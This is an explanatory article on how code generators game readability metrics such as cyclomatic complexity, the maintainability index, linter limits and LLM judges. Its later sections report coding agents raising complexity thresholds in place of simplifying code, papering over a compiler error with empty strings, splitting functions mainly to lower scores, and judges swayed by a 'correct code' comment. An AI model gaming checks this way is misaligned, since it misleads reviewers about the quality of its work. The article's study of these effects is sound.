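# Goodhart effects when code generators optimize readability metrics

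## Readability metrics and how code generators come to optimize them

A readability metric is an automatically computed score meant to estimate how easily a person can read or understand code. Familiar metrics count branches, lines, comments, or warnings from a linter, a program that checks source code against rules without running it. Software teams have used such scores since the 1970s to decide which parts of a system need rewriting, and many have built them into the tools that accept or reject changes. Developers now also use the scores with language models that write code. They ask a model for code that scores well, keep the best-scoring of several candidates, or train the model on the score. The model may then produce code that scores well but is no easier to follow.

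Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once they make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Economists had found fairly steady statistical relations between the quantity of money and variables such as interest rates and incomes, and central banks hoped to use them to steer the economy. Goodhart remarked that such regularities tend to collapse when the authorities rely on them for control. The popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 applied the idea to the auditing of British universities. The term "Goodhart's law" covers several different mechanisms.

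### Readability and understandability

Readability concerns how code looks to a reader, including whether the layout is clear, the names make sense, and a line can be read at a glance. It often goes together with understandability, which concerns whether the reader can say what the code does, but the two are separate properties.

Suppose a function fee(order) computes a delivery charge. A US order costs 30 if it weighs over 20 kg, otherwise 20 if it is express, otherwise 10. Any other order costs 60 if it weighs over 20 kg, otherwise 40. A programmer who glances at the function and finds it tidy has judged its readability. Asking the same programmer what a 25 kg express parcel to Ohio costs tests understandability. The answer is 30, because the weight rule comes before the express rule. This question is a comprehension check, a task in which a reader has to predict, explain or change what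 code does.

Researchers have no standard measure of understandability. The University of Stuttgart's *Validation of the Cognitive Complexity Metric for Code Comprehension* lists correctness, time, subjective ratings and physiological signals among the measures in use, and reports that measures within one study sometimes contradict each other. Readability metrics computed by a tool depend only on the program text, so it takes experiments to find out how well they track comprehension.

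### Counting branches

Cyclomatic complexity began as an alternative to limits on length. In the 1970s some firms kept modules manageable by capping their physical size, at 50 lines at IBM and two pages at TRW. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, objected that 50 lines made up of 25 consecutive IF statements could have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths, of which programmers would probably test only a small percentage. He proposed to measure the paths directly. His method draws the program as a graph in which each node is a block of straight-line code and each edge is a possible jump, and then computes

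v = e − n + 2p

where e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate components, which is 1 for a single function. The result is the number of linearly independent paths, a basic set from which one can build every other path. McCabe also showed that v equals the number of decisions plus one, so a tool can skip the graph and count conditions. Straight-line statements make no difference to it. A function with a thousand assignments and no branch has a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

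The count depends on the tool. Radon, which measures Python code, adds one for every *if*, *elif*, loop, *except* branch, *with*, *assert*, list comprehension and Boolean operator (*Introduction to Code Metrics*). SonarSource's code-analysis platform, SonarQube, counts different constructs in different languages. Its Java analyzer adds one for the arrow of a lambda expression, and its JavaScript analyzer adds one for a *throw* (*Understanding measures and metrics*). A limit of 10 therefore means slightly different things in different codebases.

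SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity because it thought cyclomatic complexity showed how many tests a function needs but not how hard the function is to maintain. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* compares two functions that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One sums prime numbers using two nested loops, with a condition inside them and a jump to a label. The other uses a *switch* to turn a number into "one", "a couple" or "lots". Few programmers would find them equally hard to understand, and cognitive complexity scores the first at 7 and the second at 1.

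The score adds one for each break in the linear flow of the code, adds more when those breaks are nested, and ignores shorthand that condenses several lines readably. LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity* gives the full rules for the version in clang-tidy, a C++ checker. Each *if*, *else if*, *else*, *switch*, loop, *catch*, *goto* and conditional expression adds 1, as does each sequence of logical operators. An *if*, *switch*, loop, *catch* or conditional expression also adds its current nesting depth, but *else* and *else if* do not. A *switch* adds the same amount however many cases it has.

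The two counts for fee(order), in Python with nested *if*, *elif* and *else*, run as follows.

```python
def fee(order):                     # cyclomatic  cognitive
    if order.country == "US":       #     +1         +1
        if order.weight_kg > 20:    #     +1         +2
            return 30
        elif order.express:         #     +1         +1
            return 20
        else:                       #                +1
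            return 10
    elif order.weight_kg > 20:      #     +1         +1
        return 60
    else:                           #                +1
        return 40
```

The function has four decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 5. McCabe's graph gives the same result. The four decisions, five *return* statements and one exit make 10 nodes, connected by 13 edges, and 13 − 10 + 2 = 5. For cognitive complexity, the outer *if* adds 1, the inner *if* adds 2 because it is nested one level deep, and the two *elif* and two *else* branches add 1 each, for a total of 7.

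If the programmer writes the non-US branch as an *else* containing a new *if* and *else*, the cognitive complexity rises to 9, but the behaviour and the cyclomatic complexity don't change. Campbell would presumably consider this intended, since the flatter version gets the better score. She writes that SonarSource knew that if it measured something "you will try to improve it", so the company set out to raise the score only for constructs that take extra effort to understand.

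### Length, volume and the maintainability index

Function length is the simplest measure, but a tool still has to define what counts as a line. SonarSource counts physical lines that contain something other than whitespace or a comment. By that rule, fee(order) has 12 lines.

Halstead volume measures size in a way that does not depend on line breaks. Each symbol in the program is either an operator, such as a plus sign or a comparison, or an operand, such as a variable or a constant. The volume is

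V = N log₂ η

where N is the total number of operators and operands and η is the number of distinct ones. Volume grows when code gets longer and when it uses a larger vocabulary. The difficulty lies in the counting. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007), in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability*, complain that nobody has settled what an operator or an operand is in languages such as Java and C#. The effect can be large even in a dozen lines of Python. With only the comparison signs in fee(order) as operators and the things they compare as operands, N is 9, η is 6 and the volume is about 23. Add the keywords and dots as operators and the remaining names and constants as operands, and N is 37, η is 19 and the volume is about 157.

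The maintainability index combines these quantities into one number. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced it in 1992, and Van Deursen (2014) recounts its origin in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*. Engineers at Hewlett-Packard rated the maintainability of a number of their systems, written in C and Pascal and between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long, on a scale from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister computed 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. With its optional comment term, the formula as Heitlager and colleagues give it is

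MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.46 C)

where V is Halstead volume, G cyclomatic complexity, L lines of code and C the share of comment lines, each as an average per module. A higher value is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain.

Microsoft put a version without the comment term into its Visual Studio development environment. Microsoft's *Code metrics* explains that the original had no lower bound, and that differences below zero told programmers nothing useful. The company therefore cut the scale off at zero and shrank the remaining range, from 0 to 171, to run from 0 to 100:

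MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171)

Scores of 20 and above show as green, 10 to 19 as yellow, and 0 to 9 as red. Microsoft chose these bands so that red would almost certainly mean a real problem. They are more lenient than the cut-offs of 65 and 85 that van Deursen reports from a 1994 paper on the index, which convert to about 38 and 50 on the new scale if one ignores the comment term.

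The coefficients determine what an optimizer would work on. Under Microsoft's formula, fee(order) scores about 60 with the larger of the two volumes above and about 66 with the smaller. Removing all four decisions would raise the score by about half a point if volume and length stayed fixed, while halving the number of lines would raise it by about six and a half. So the index mostly measures size, and van Deursen argues on similar grounds that a developer is better off looking at lines of code directly.

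The comment term weighs more than either. Radon keeps it but changes 2.46 to 2.4, converts the percentage of comment lines to radians, and rescales the whole index to Microsoft's range. In Radon's version, code with 10% comment lines scores almost 18 points higher than the same code without comments. The gain keeps growing until comments make up about 59% of the lines. Radon's documentation calls the index "a very experimental metric" and advises users to take it less seriously than the others.

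### Comments, issues and learned models

Comment density is also used as a metric by itself. SonarSource's printed formula divides comment lines by the sum of comment lines and all physical lines, then multiplies by 100. However, its examples, such as 50% for a file with equal numbers of comment lines and lines of code, work only if the formula uses lines of code instead of physical lines. Empty comment lines and rows of asterisks do not count, but each line of commented-out code does. Such code may be common, since Heitlager and colleagues say it made up most of the comments in the systems they saw as consultants. In Python, documentation strings are ordinary strings to the interpreter, so it is unclear whether they should count as comments. Radon has an option to count multi-line strings as comments in the maintainability index, with a warning that not all of them are documentation.

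A static analyzer, such as a linter, produces a different sort of measure. It checks code against a list of rules, reports each violation as an issue, and counts the issues, usually per thousand lines of code. A complexity score can add to this count if it crosses a threshold. Clang-tidy, for instance, flags a function whose cognitive complexity exceeds 25 unless the user sets another limit. The count doesn't reflect any other differences in complexity, so under the default limit a function that scores 7 and one that scores 25 both add nothing to it.

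SonarQube also estimates how many minutes it would take to fix each rule violation, and adds up the estimates for all maintainability issues to get the project's technical debt. It divides this by the estimated time to write the code, which is 30 minutes a line by default. In SonarSource's example, 122,563 minutes of debt on 63,987 lines gives a ratio of 6.4%. The standard scale gives an A up to 5% and a B above that up to 10%, so the example gets a B. A longer program with the same issues can get a better grade because the debt is divided by a larger number.

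Learned readability models are trained on people's opinions of code. Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer established the approach around 2010. They asked students to rate short Java snippets for readability, computed features of each snippet such as line length, indentation and the number of identifiers, and trained a classifier to predict the ratings. *A Comprehensive Model for Code Readability* (2018), by Simone Scalabrino and colleagues, added textual features, such as whether the words in identifiers appear in a dictionary and whether comments and code share a vocabulary. Such models estimate the probability that readers would call a new snippet readable. This is closer to a reader's judgement than a count of branches is, but the raters judged only how readable the code seemed to them. A model that reproduced their ratings perfectly could still be wrong about whether they understood the code.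 The maintainability index belongs to the same family, since two researchers fitted its four-input formula to engineers' opinions.

### From the score to the generator

A readability score affects generated code only if some part of the generation process responds to it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies on improving the quality of code from language models and sorts the techniques by whether they act before generation, during it, in a loop afterwards, or in training. Five channels matter most for readability metrics.

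Prompting is the lightest way to make a code generator optimize readability metrics. A developer tells the model to write short functions with low complexity and plenty of comments, or gives an explicit limit for a metric. The model can then optimize the metric only to the extent that it can estimate its own score.

In an analyzer loop, a program runs the analyzer on each draft and returns the report to the model for revision until the issues fall or the budget runs out, so the model doesn't have to guess the results. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of up to five rounds that used complexity scores to help failed programs pass their tests. The feedback named five influential metrics and asked for code with "different values" of them, whether higher or lower.

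In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n candidate programs, a scoring rule ranks them, and the developer sees only the top-ranked one. The model itself does not change. Kadam tests a ranker that gives weight to analyzer findings, at budgets of four, eight and sixteen calls.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can use a readability metric as the training reward, scoring each program the model writes and adjusting the model's parameters to make high-scoring programs more likely. The model keeps this tendency after training, even when nobody mentions the metric.

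Finally, a quality gate blocks a change whose metrics don't meet set thresholds. SonarSource lets users set conditions on most of its metrics and reports the result as OK or ERROR. A coding agent that gets an ERROR has to rewrite the change until it passes.

The channels apply pressure at different points on the scale. fee(order), with a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and a cognitive complexity of 7, passes the usual gates, so they give a model no incentive to change it. A ranker or reward that favours lower complexity still scores a version with 4 above one with 5, and a version with 1 above both, even at levels where a human reviewer would no longer care about the difference.

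Mandatory complexity limits were also in use long before these code generators. McCabe describes a project whose programmers had to calculate the complexity of each module as they wrote it. If it exceeded 10, a limit he thought "reasonable, but not magical", they had to split off subfunctions or redo the software. The project exempted only long *case* statements, for which the limit had seemed unreasonable.

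## The case for using static metrics as targets

People who want to keep static metrics as targets can accept Goodhart's law. A team may limit function length or complexity even though it knows a code generator will sometimes meet the limit in unhelpful ways. It does so because the measurements take almost no compute, give the same result on every run, and are available to the model while it is still working on the code. Tests then catch changes that break behaviour, and human reviewers catch changes that meet the limit but make the code worse.

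Quick, automated checks are attractive because language models can generate so much code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product at OpenAI for which coding agents, language models that edit files and run tools by themselves, wrote about a million lines in five months. The engineers directing them averaged 3.5 pull requests, or proposed changes, per person per day. Few people could read that much code closely, but a linter can check every line. The team wrote its own lint rules for things like naming and file size, and put repair instructions for the agent in the error messages.

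### Extreme values

The argument is most convincing for outliers. A function with a complexity score 50% higher than another's is not necessarily harder to read. But if a function scores a hundred times higher than anything else in the codebase, somebody should inspect it. The score may be harmless, for example if a program generated the function and nobody has to maintain it by hand, but more often there is a real problem. Extreme scores are still worth checking even when gaming has made moderate scores mostly uninformative.

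*SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs, applies the same idea to agent-written code. Its creators observe that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions instead of distributing it across smaller ones. They measure this as erosion, the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. In the version used by Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, each function has a mass of

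c √n

where c is its cyclomatic complexity and n its number of lines, leaving out blanks and comments. Ten functions like fee(order), each with a complexity of 5 and 12 lines, have a total mass of about 173. One function with a complexity of 30 and 100 lines has a mass of 300. A codebase with all eleven has an erosion of 63%, nearly two-thirds of its complexity in one place.

Code with low scores also tends to have more defects and take longer to fix. In *Code Red* (2022), Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg used the CodeScene tool to analyze 30,737 files from 39 proprietary codebases. The low-quality code contained 15 times more defects than the high-quality code, and developers took 124% longer on average to resolve issues in it. Tornhill works for the company that makes CodeScene. The correlation also doesn't establish that messy code causes defects, since a difficult problem could produce both.

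*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect. It compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adoption raised static analysis warnings by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months, and a further statistical model linked the extra warnings and complexity to slower development later. So the metrics seem to track something that matters in ordinary projects. The study did not test what happens when an agent works to lower them.

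### Gates and thresholds

Each condition in a quality gate consists of a metric, a comparison operator and an error value. "Reliability issues > 0", for example, fails any change that introduces a reliability issue. SonarSource's *Understanding quality gates* explains that a condition can apply to the whole codebase or only to new code, and that SonarQube Cloud checks only new code in a pull request. A team can therefore adopt a strict gate on an old project without first fixing all the existing code. The team can also set its code-hosting platform to block changes that fail from being merged.

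SonarSource's default gate requires an A for reliability, security and maintainability, test coverage of at least 80% and no more than 3% duplicated lines. It has no separate condition for complexity. A change of 100 lines can earn an A for maintainability even with 150 minutes of estimated repairs. SonarSource acknowledges that some debt gets through this way, and suggests a condition of zero new issues for teams that want none.

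A linter threshold usually applies to a single function or file. ESLint, a linter for JavaScript and TypeScript, reports functions whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds a maximum, 20 by default. The rule's documentation, *complexity*, recommends turning the rule off if a team can't determine an appropriate limit.

Some code deserves an exception, and the form of the exception determines whether ESLint reports later increases in the code's score. Suppose the limit is 20 and a function scores 22. If a developer suppresses the warning with a comment, ESLint will not report the function even if its score later rises to 60. If the developer instead raises the limit to 22, ESLint will report the function again when it reaches 23.

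ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a compromise for projects with many old violations. ESLint records how many times each file breaks each rule and hides those violations until the number rises. If a file goes from two violations of a rule to five, ESLint reports all five, because the count does not identify which are new. A function over the complexity limit counts as one violation whether it scores 22 or 60, so raising the limit controls complexity more tightly than suppressing violations.

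An agent allowed to raise thresholds can still defeat them through a series of small increases, but each increase appears in the code change, where a reviewer can question it.

### Linter feedback to a coding agent

The software engineer Birgitta Böckeler described her experience with this arrangement in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (May 2026). She used AI to rebuild an existing internal dashboard that shows community managers the activity in their chat spaces. The AI wrote the new version from scratch in TypeScript and React, usually with Claude Sonnet and often with Cursor's composer-2 model for implementation. She gave it hardly any written guidance on code quality because she wanted to see how well it would do with feedback alone.

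She set ESLint limits on the number of function arguments, file length, function length and cyclomatic complexity, none of which the default preset enabled. She also replaced some of ESLint's standard messages with advice to the agent. In the message about variables without a specific type, she told the agent to use its judgement and, if it decided against adding a type, to suppress the warning and give a reason. For numerical limits, the agent could raise the threshold slightly if it thought refactoring was unnecessary or impossible.

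Much of this worked. The length limits led the agent to break long code into smaller functions and components, and Böckeler found quite a bit of that refactoring useful. The suppressed warnings and raised thresholds gave her a good place to start her code review. However, the agent frequently raised the complexity limit when it could have simplified the code, which it did with no other rule, and it suggested good refactorings once she pressed it. She later discovered that she had written no guidance for complexity, so she had never told the agent that raising the limit should be a rare exception. She concludes that the wording of lint messages can make quite a difference. That is plausible, but this was one unguided rule in one project, and complexity may simply be harder to reduce than length.

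The length limits had a side effect in the React code. React builds a page from components, which are functions that each produce one part of the page and take their inputs as properties. As the agent split components into smaller ones, values had to pass through more of them, and Böckeler saw a "worrying trend" of components with very many properties.

Suppose a React page stores a date range that only a chart label uses. If the page contains a panel, the panel contains a chart and the chart contains the label, then the panel and the chart each need a property just to pass the date range on. Every component is short, but a reader has to open all four to find where the label gets its date range. A limit on function arguments doesn't prevent this, because a React component receives all its properties in a single object.

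Böckeler was pleasantly surprised by how much static analysis could cover, and the checks increased her trust in the code. She still wonders whether they could create "a false sense of security and an illusion of quality", since they miss aspects of quality that depend on meaning. Each new set of rules also turned up more issues, some important and some irrelevant, and she worries that too much feedback could push an agent into over-engineered refactorings. She found that raw data on coupling between files was of little use to the AI by itself. Her account covers one application, and she did not build a version without the linter for comparison.

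### Loops with tests

An analyzer loop can also use tests to decide which revisions to keep. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o 470 Python tasks from a security benchmark and checked the code with two analyzers. Bandit looks for security weaknesses, while Pylint checks conventions, likely errors and structure. In each round, the loop inserted descriptions of selected issues at the relevant lines and asked the model to fix them. The researchers tried selecting one, two, three, five or all issues at a time, for up to ten rounds.

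The loop kept a revision only if its fitness was at least as high as that of the previous version. They defined the fitness of a program S as

f(S) = −δ(S) if S passes all its tests, and −∞ otherwise

where δ(S) is the total weight of its issues. A high-severity security issue weighs 30, and any Pylint message weighs 3. Once a program passed its tests, the loop could not exchange it for a tidier version that failed. If the old and new versions both failed, it kept the one with the lower issue weight.

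The results with two issues per round were as follows.

| Share of programs | Aspect | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Bandit | Security | 45.05% | 13.41% |
| With Pylint convention messages | Readability | 85.93% | 18.24% |
| With Pylint refactor messages | Maintainability | 16.70% | 2.20% |
| Passing all tests | Correctness | 36.70% | 46.59% |

The fall from 45.05% to 13.41% is therefore a security result. The readability result concerns conventions such as naming, line length and documentation strings, and nobody tested whether people found the revised programs easier to understand. GPT-4o resolved between 83% and 89% of the messages about missing documentation strings, but Pylint's check for a missing string doesn't test whether the new one is informative. "Too many branches", a message about control flow, was one of only three kinds of message that became more common.

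It is also hard to credit the analyzers with the higher pass rate, because the prompts included error details when a program failed its tests. More than half of the programs still failed at the end, and the test gate could not protect whatever behaviour was already correct in them. The gate itself looks worthwhile, since Kadam finds in the wider literature that analyzer loops preserved correctness mainly when they had a test or fitness gate. However, Kadam's own tests at matched budgets are less favourable to such loops.

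Chapados and colleagues tested complexity feedback on four models current in 2026. After each turn in which an agent changed code, it received a list of the changed functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6 and a request to bring them within that limit. A control group received the same general instructions without measurements. Compared with the control, complexity feedback significantly reduced erosion for all four models on two of the three benchmarks. For GPT-6 Luna on SlopCodeBench, erosion fell from about 70% to less than 1%. When the researchers added reports on test coverage, they found no detectable effect on held-out correctness for any model, but they could not exclude losses of several percentage points.

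The researchers then checked how much of the improvement came from splitting functions. In the code from both groups, they merged eligible single-use functions back into their callers and recalculated erosion. On SlopCodeBench, only 8 to 18% of the difference remained for three of the models. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents reconstruct Python libraries, between 3 and 46% remained. Total branching did fall by 14 to 21% for the same three models on SlopCodeBench, but on Commit0 it barely changed for two of them. Researchers can therefore detect this kind of splitting, but code reviewers would not normally run such a calculation.

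### What has to be true

The case for targets assumes that a lower count means easier reading. With a lenient limit, this only has to be true for extreme code, and replacing a function with a complexity of 60 plausibly helps in most cases. With a limit of 6, or a reward for every point of reduction, small differences must also matter to readers. Böckeler judged the refactorings in her own project, but neither Blyth and colleagues nor Chapados and colleagues measured readers' comprehension.

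The argument also assumes that reviewers can see the abuse that remains. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) gives an example involving a compiler instead of a readability metric. Doernenburg asked an agent to connect a Mac application to GitLab, a code-hosting service. Some requests can include an access token but don't need one, and the agent had wrongly made the token compulsory. When this caused a compiler error, the agent supplied an empty string wherever the token was missing. The code compiled and worked, but every call now had to follow the convention that an empty string meant "no token". The proper fix was to make the token optional, which in Swift takes only a question mark in the function's declaration. Doernenburg argues that it took an experienced developer to notice the problem.

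Review of that quality takes time, which teams hope to save by using metrics. Lopopolo's team did not require human review, and accepted code that departed from human style as long as it was correct, maintainable and legible to later agents. A team that does review can start with the suppressed warnings and raised thresholds, as Böckeler did. But those exceptions only mark places where the agent did not meet the limit. If the agent meets the limit by splitting a function badly, the linter reports nothing, and the reviewer has no particular reason to look there.

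## The case against: improving the score while the code stays as hard to read

Critics of metric targets rarely want to get rid of the metrics. They think reviewers should use a score to decide where to look, and that nobody should reward a generator for improving it. A team that follows this advice still computes the complexity of every function an agent writes and has a person read the ones that stand out, but it keeps the number out of the prompt, the ranking and the training reward.

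Hillel Wayne, in *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of Goodhart's law. In the weak version, people game a metric because they have an incentive to, for example by closing bug reports spuriously to lower the count. In the strong version, even honest pursuit of a metric does harm when taken far enough, because the metric only approximates what people want. Wayne believes the strong version, and his examples include cyclomatic complexity and function size. He regards both as proxies for legibility that fail when the reader has to understand a whole module instead of one function. Too many functions can then obscure the code and the flow of data.

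If Wayne is right, a code generator that keeps every function short without gaming the metric may still produce a module that is harder to follow.

Wayne thinks adding more metrics doesn't solve the problem either. A weighted sum such as 0.7X + 0.3Y is still a single metric and is subject to Goodhart's law, which would also apply to the maintainability index. Teams that track X and Y separately can get stuck when every change that improves one hurts the other. Wayne advises using one's best engineering judgement but admits that this is neither actionable nor scalable, which is a serious weakness when agents can write a million lines in five months.

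*Code Quality Metrics Are Guides, Not Goals*, from the software consultancy Atomic Object, recommends that developers take a tool's reports seriously, solve any real problem and move on, without a number to reach. It illustrates the danger of a target with test coverage, the share of code that runs during tests. For a function that greets a person by name with "Good morning" or "Good evening", two tests that check only whether the result is a string bring coverage to 100%, and both would still pass if the function ignored the name. Complexity limits encourage something similar, since many developers will extract as many helpers as they can from a complicated function to lower its complexity count.

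### Splitting functions

The arithmetic of cyclomatic complexity favours this. Suppose a program contains D decisions and a programmer distributes them over k functions without adding or removing any. A function with d decisions has a complexity of d + 1, so

total complexity = D + k

mean complexity = (D + k) / k = 1 + D/k

Each additional function raises the total cyclomatic complexity by one and lowers the mean. Dividing D decision points evenly among k functions also lowers the maximum, at best to 1 + D/k rounded up. Splitting therefore slightly worsens a score based on the total but improves one based on the mean or the maximum. Linter limits usually apply to each function separately, and the maintainability index uses averages.

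The delivery-charge function from earlier has four decisions. Splitting it by country gives the following code.

```python
def fee(order):                     # cyclomatic  cognitive
    if order.country == "US":       #     +1         +1
        return us_fee(order)
    return other_fee(order)

def us_fee(order):
    if order.weight_kg > 20:        #     +1         +1
        return 30
    if order.express:               #     +1         +1
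        return 20
    return 10

def other_fee(order):
    if order.weight_kg > 20:        #     +1         +1
        return 60
    return 40
```

Four of the measures below improve, but total cyclomatic complexity and the total number of lines get worse.

| Measure | One function | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 4 | 4 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 5 | 3 |
| Mean cyclomatic complexity | 5 | 2.33 |
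| Total cyclomatic complexity | 5 | 7 |
| Total cognitive complexity | 7 | 4 |
| Lines in the longest function | 12 | 6 |
| Lines in total | 12 | 14 |

The maintainability index would improve too. If the tool averages over functions, the mean length falls from 12 lines to under 5, and the length term alone adds about nine points on Microsoft's scale.

Cognitive complexity drops from 7 to 4 because the new version splits the function and also replaces *else* and *elif* with early returns, which the metric does not count. Early returns alone would lower the score to 6. The split alone would leave the total at 7, because the new *else* in fee(order) adds as much as the reduced nesting removes.

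These changes leave every delivery charge the same, but a reader who wants to check them all now has to look in three places instead of one. To find the price of a 25 kg express parcel to Ohio, the reader has to open two functions and still notice that the weight rule comes before the express rule.

Few programmers would mind this change in 14 lines of code, but it also works on much larger functions. In the earlier example, a function with a complexity of 30 and ten small ones produced an erosion of 63%. The large function contains 29 decisions. Splitting it into four functions with seven or eight decisions each gives complexities of 8, 8, 8 and 9. Total complexity rises from 30 to 33, but erosion falls from 63% to zero because no function exceeds 10 any more. Splits of this kind produced most of the improvement on SlopCodeBench for three of the four models that Chapados and colleagues tested.

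Splitting code into helpers makes it easier to read when each helper's name and contract (what it takes, returns and changes) let the reader skip its body. A programmer who sees `is_business_day(date)` in a scheduling function can usually read on without checking how it works. The call replaces several lines about weekends and holidays with a single idea, and anyone who doubts the helper can test it separately.

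If a programmer instead cut fee(order) in the middle and moved the rest to handle_remaining_cases(order, is_us), the reader would need to know which cases fee had already handled to understand the helper, and so would have to read both functions together. The complexity counts would be the same for this split and a good one if both left the same number of decisions in each function.

The split by country helps some readers but not others. Someone who only wants to know whether a parcel to France is charged the US rate can stop at `fee(order)`, but someone who wants the amount has to open a helper. The split would be more useful if the US rules grew to fifty lines, or if another part of the program needed them.

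A lookup table could also lower the count without splitting fee(order), by removing most of its branches while keeping all the rules. Atomic Object argues that a complex function may need analysis, extensive refactoring or even rethinking, and that the job is finished when people can understand it.

### Docstrings and comments

Documentation is even easier to add than functions. A docstring is a string at the start of a Python function that describes what the function does, and many linters require one. The following docstring would meet the requirement.

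```python
def other_fee(order):
    """Calculate the other fee.

    Args:
        order: The order.

    Returns:
        The fee.
    """
    if order.weight_kg > 20:
        return 60
    return 40
```

The docstring takes eight lines, twice as many as the code, and repeats what the first line of the function already makes clear. A more useful docstring would be "Delivery charge outside the US, where express costs nothing extra." The code has no express rule for these orders, but a reader cannot tell from the code whether the omission is deliberate.

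A maintainability index with a comment term rewards both docstrings if it counts them as comments, and rewards the longer one more. In Radon's version, the comment term adds

(100 / 171) × 50 sin √(2.4 c)

points to the index, where c is the percentage of comment lines converted from degrees to radians. For 10% comments, c is 0.175, the square root is 0.647, its sine is 0.603, and the gain is 17.6 points. Other shares give the following gains over uncommented code.

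| Comment lines | Points added |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 12.9 |
| 10% | 17.6 |
| 20% | 23.2 |
| 30% | 26.3 |
| 50% | 29.0 |

A module that goes from 5% to 20% comments gains about ten points, more than it would gain from halving its length. The first comments added raise the score the most. Adding two comment lines above the original fee(order), such as "Fee function" and "Calculates the fee", makes comments 2 of 14 lines and raises the function's score from about 60 to about 81. If the tool also counted the comments towards length, the gain would shrink by only about a point and a half. Microsoft's version has no comment term, so these comments would not raise the score.

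Redundant comments take time to read and can become wrong when the code changes, but they may do little harm to coding agents. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents' work on cleaner and messier versions of the same repositories. As a check, the researchers deleted section banners, paraphrases of the next line, verbose docstrings on private helpers and leftover debugging remarks from whichever version had more of them. They concluded that such comments did not explain the difference in how much text the agents took in. The check measured the agents' token use, and human readers may react differently.

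### Renaming and LLM judges

Renaming variables doesn't change branch counts. Replacing *order* with *current_order_object_instance* throughout the code also leaves Halstead volume unchanged, because it adds no operators or operands. New names can affect only measures that depend on the words in the code, such as linter naming rules, learned readability models and ratings from LLM judges (language models that assess code against a rubric).

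The longer name contains four ordinary English words, but three of them add no information. Replacing *w* with *weight_kg* adds both the quantity and the unit. A model that checks identifiers against a dictionary, like the one by Scalabrino and colleagues, could miss this difference. It might even score the first change higher, because "kg" is not an ordinary English word.

An LLM judge ought to do better, since it can consider what names mean. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tested whether superficial edits change such judges' verdicts. The study used 200 beginner-level contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem and all comments removed. Six models judged whether each solution was correct, before and after edits that did not change what the program did. One edit added the comment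 "correct code" at the top, and another replaced each variable name with 24 random letters.

The table gives the share of incorrect Python programs that four of the judges rightly rejected.

| Judge | Original | With "correct code" comment | With random 24-letter names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 65.3% | 69.0% |
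| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 58.1% | 81.9% |

The judges usually became more lenient towards correct programs too, so the edits seem to have biased them towards approval. Random names had this effect in 80% of the cases tested, though the average shift was only 4.3 percentage points. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code, single-letter names made the judge harsher, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this leniency increased with name length.

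Comments could also lead judges to reject correct code. When Moon and colleagues added comments that described the wrong task, GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight made Gemini 2.0 Flash approve more programs, both correct and incorrect. Its rejection rate for incorrect programs fell from 64% to 47%. Asking the judge to write test cases first roughly halved the average shift on incorrect programs, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy on unedited code from 71.6% to about 67%.

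It is less clear why a judge would react like this. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges for software engineering, suggests that a judge can treat longer explanations and comments as "more rigorous". That is consistent with the reaction to the unused functions and perhaps to the long names.

The experiment tested judgments of correctness, so it does not show directly that judges overrate readability. Its random names are also worse than anything a code generator would normally choose, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current judges may be more robust. Still, a readability rubric leaves more room for impressions than a question with a right answer does. Someone who uses an LLM judge to rank candidate programs could easily repeat the test by lengthening the names in a sample of programs and checking whether the ratings rise.

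### Suppressed warnings and raised limits

An agent that can edit files can remove a warning without changing the code that caused it. Most linters let a programmer switch off a rule with a special comment. thai-lint's *lazy ignores linter*, a tool that looks for unexplained suppressions, gives the example "# noqa: PLR0912", which silences a Python linter's warning about too many branches. The function keeps the same branches and cyclomatic complexity, but the issue count falls by one.

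Raising a limit, as Böckeler's agent often did, can remove many warnings at once. If a project has 40 functions with complexities between 21 and 25, changing the limit from 20 to 25 removes 40 warnings. A team can detect both suppressed warnings and raised limits by recording the complexity scores as well as the number of warnings.

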